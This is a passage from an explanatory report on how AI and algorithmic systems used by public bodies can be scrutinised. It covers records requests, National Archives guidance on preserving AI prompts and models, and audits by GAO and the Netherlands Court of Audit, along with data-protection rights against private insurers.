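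La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had less success when it asked the national family benefits fund for the code of the algorithm that chooses which households to check for errors and overpayments. By November 2023 the fund had released versions it no longer used but refused to release the current one. The group could show that a low income had raised a household's score in the old versions, but not whether this was still true. Benefits agencies commonly argue that publishing such code would help people cheat. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact score that triggers a check, but a weaker one for withholding fairness test results, which a fraudster couldn't use to decide what to put on a form.

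### Which AI records survive

A records request can only produce records that the agency has kept. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains which AI materials American agencies must preserve. It does not cover what they must release.

| Material | Is it likely to be a federal record? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers saved in an agency's system and used for official business | Yes |
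| Answers that nobody acted on | No |
| A log of staff's AI use that the agency only stores | No |
| The same log, once the agency uses it in an investigation | Yes |
| Documents about buying and running an AI system | Yes |
| Models or code written by or for the agency | Yes |
| Ordinary commercial software such as ChatGPT or Gemini | No |

Under these rules, the wording of a caseworker's prompt might be lost while the resulting summary stays in the claimant's file. Information that stays on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count as received by the agency. Even when a prompt is a record, the agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer useful, if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and it has no legal or financial importance. If a prompt only served to produce a later document, the agency can destroy it once that document exists.

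Requiring agencies to keep every question an employee types into a chatbot would be unreasonable. A prompt that leads to a fraud check is different, because a claimant who appeals may need to know what the caseworker asked. The National Archives leaves each agency to decide what its legal and business needs require. An agency that expects appeals could therefore keep these prompts, along with the model's name and the date, and would be wise to decide this before staff start using the system.

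The guidance also distinguishes commercial models from customised ones. An off-the-shelf product becomes a federal record if the agency or its contractor modifies it enough to make the code unique. A model fine-tuned on an agency's past decisions might qualify, although the guidance does not mention fine-tuning. If it does qualify, the agency would need an approved schedule for deleting it, even though the GSA contract clause normally requires the supplier to delete such models when a contract ends.

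### State auditors

State auditors check how public bodies spend money and carry out their duties, and don't have to rely on what an agency chooses to publish. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can go to court if an agency refuses to provide them. It also audits the Defense Department and has staff with security clearances, so it can examine systems that never appear in the public inventory.

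So far, much of this work has concerned paperwork. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it checked for the 2022 financial year. Two agencies had listed items they later decided were not AI. GAO's February 2026 finding on Homeland Security and its report on AI purchases also dealt mainly with what agencies had documented. These checks matter because an auditor can hardly examine a system that nobody has listed, but they would not show whether an assistant treats two claimants alike.

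In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using, from simple decision rules to image analysis. It assessed each against the same requirements, which covered management and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six did not, and their risks included bias, unauthorised access and weak control over the algorithm's performance.

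The Dutch auditors used a common standard, which many audits of AI lack, and published the results. However, they mostly checked whether each organisation had its algorithm under control, so a pass did not prove that the algorithm treated everyone fairly. The audit also came out before ChatGPT. A language model whose supplier can replace it at a few days' notice would be harder to audit this way, because the findings might be out of date before publication.

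An auditor with the same powers could run the university's letters through the benefits assistant, read the system prompt, compare the results with real cases and publish the findings without the software company's permission. An English council's external auditor has a legal right to see its documents, but normally concentrates on the accounts and whether the council gets value for money. To examine the assistant, the auditor would need someone who knew how to test it and a reason to look. A complaint from the university, with the results from the consumer app attached, might be reason enough.

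### Private companies

A private insurer that used the same assistant to sort claims would not have to list it in a government inventory, answer freedom of information requests about it or admit a state auditor. The EU's database will cover some suppliers to private businesses, including sellers of high-risk recruitment systems, but the businesses that use these systems generally won't have to register.

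Individuals have a little more power than researchers do. In Britain and the EU, data protection law lets people ask an organisation, public or private, for the personal data it holds about them. A customer could ask the insurer for the assistant's summary of her claim and any suggestion of fraud it had attached, and she might find a mistake. To find out whether the assistant was more suspicious of people with foreign names, she would also need other customers' summaries, which the insurer would be right to refuse her.
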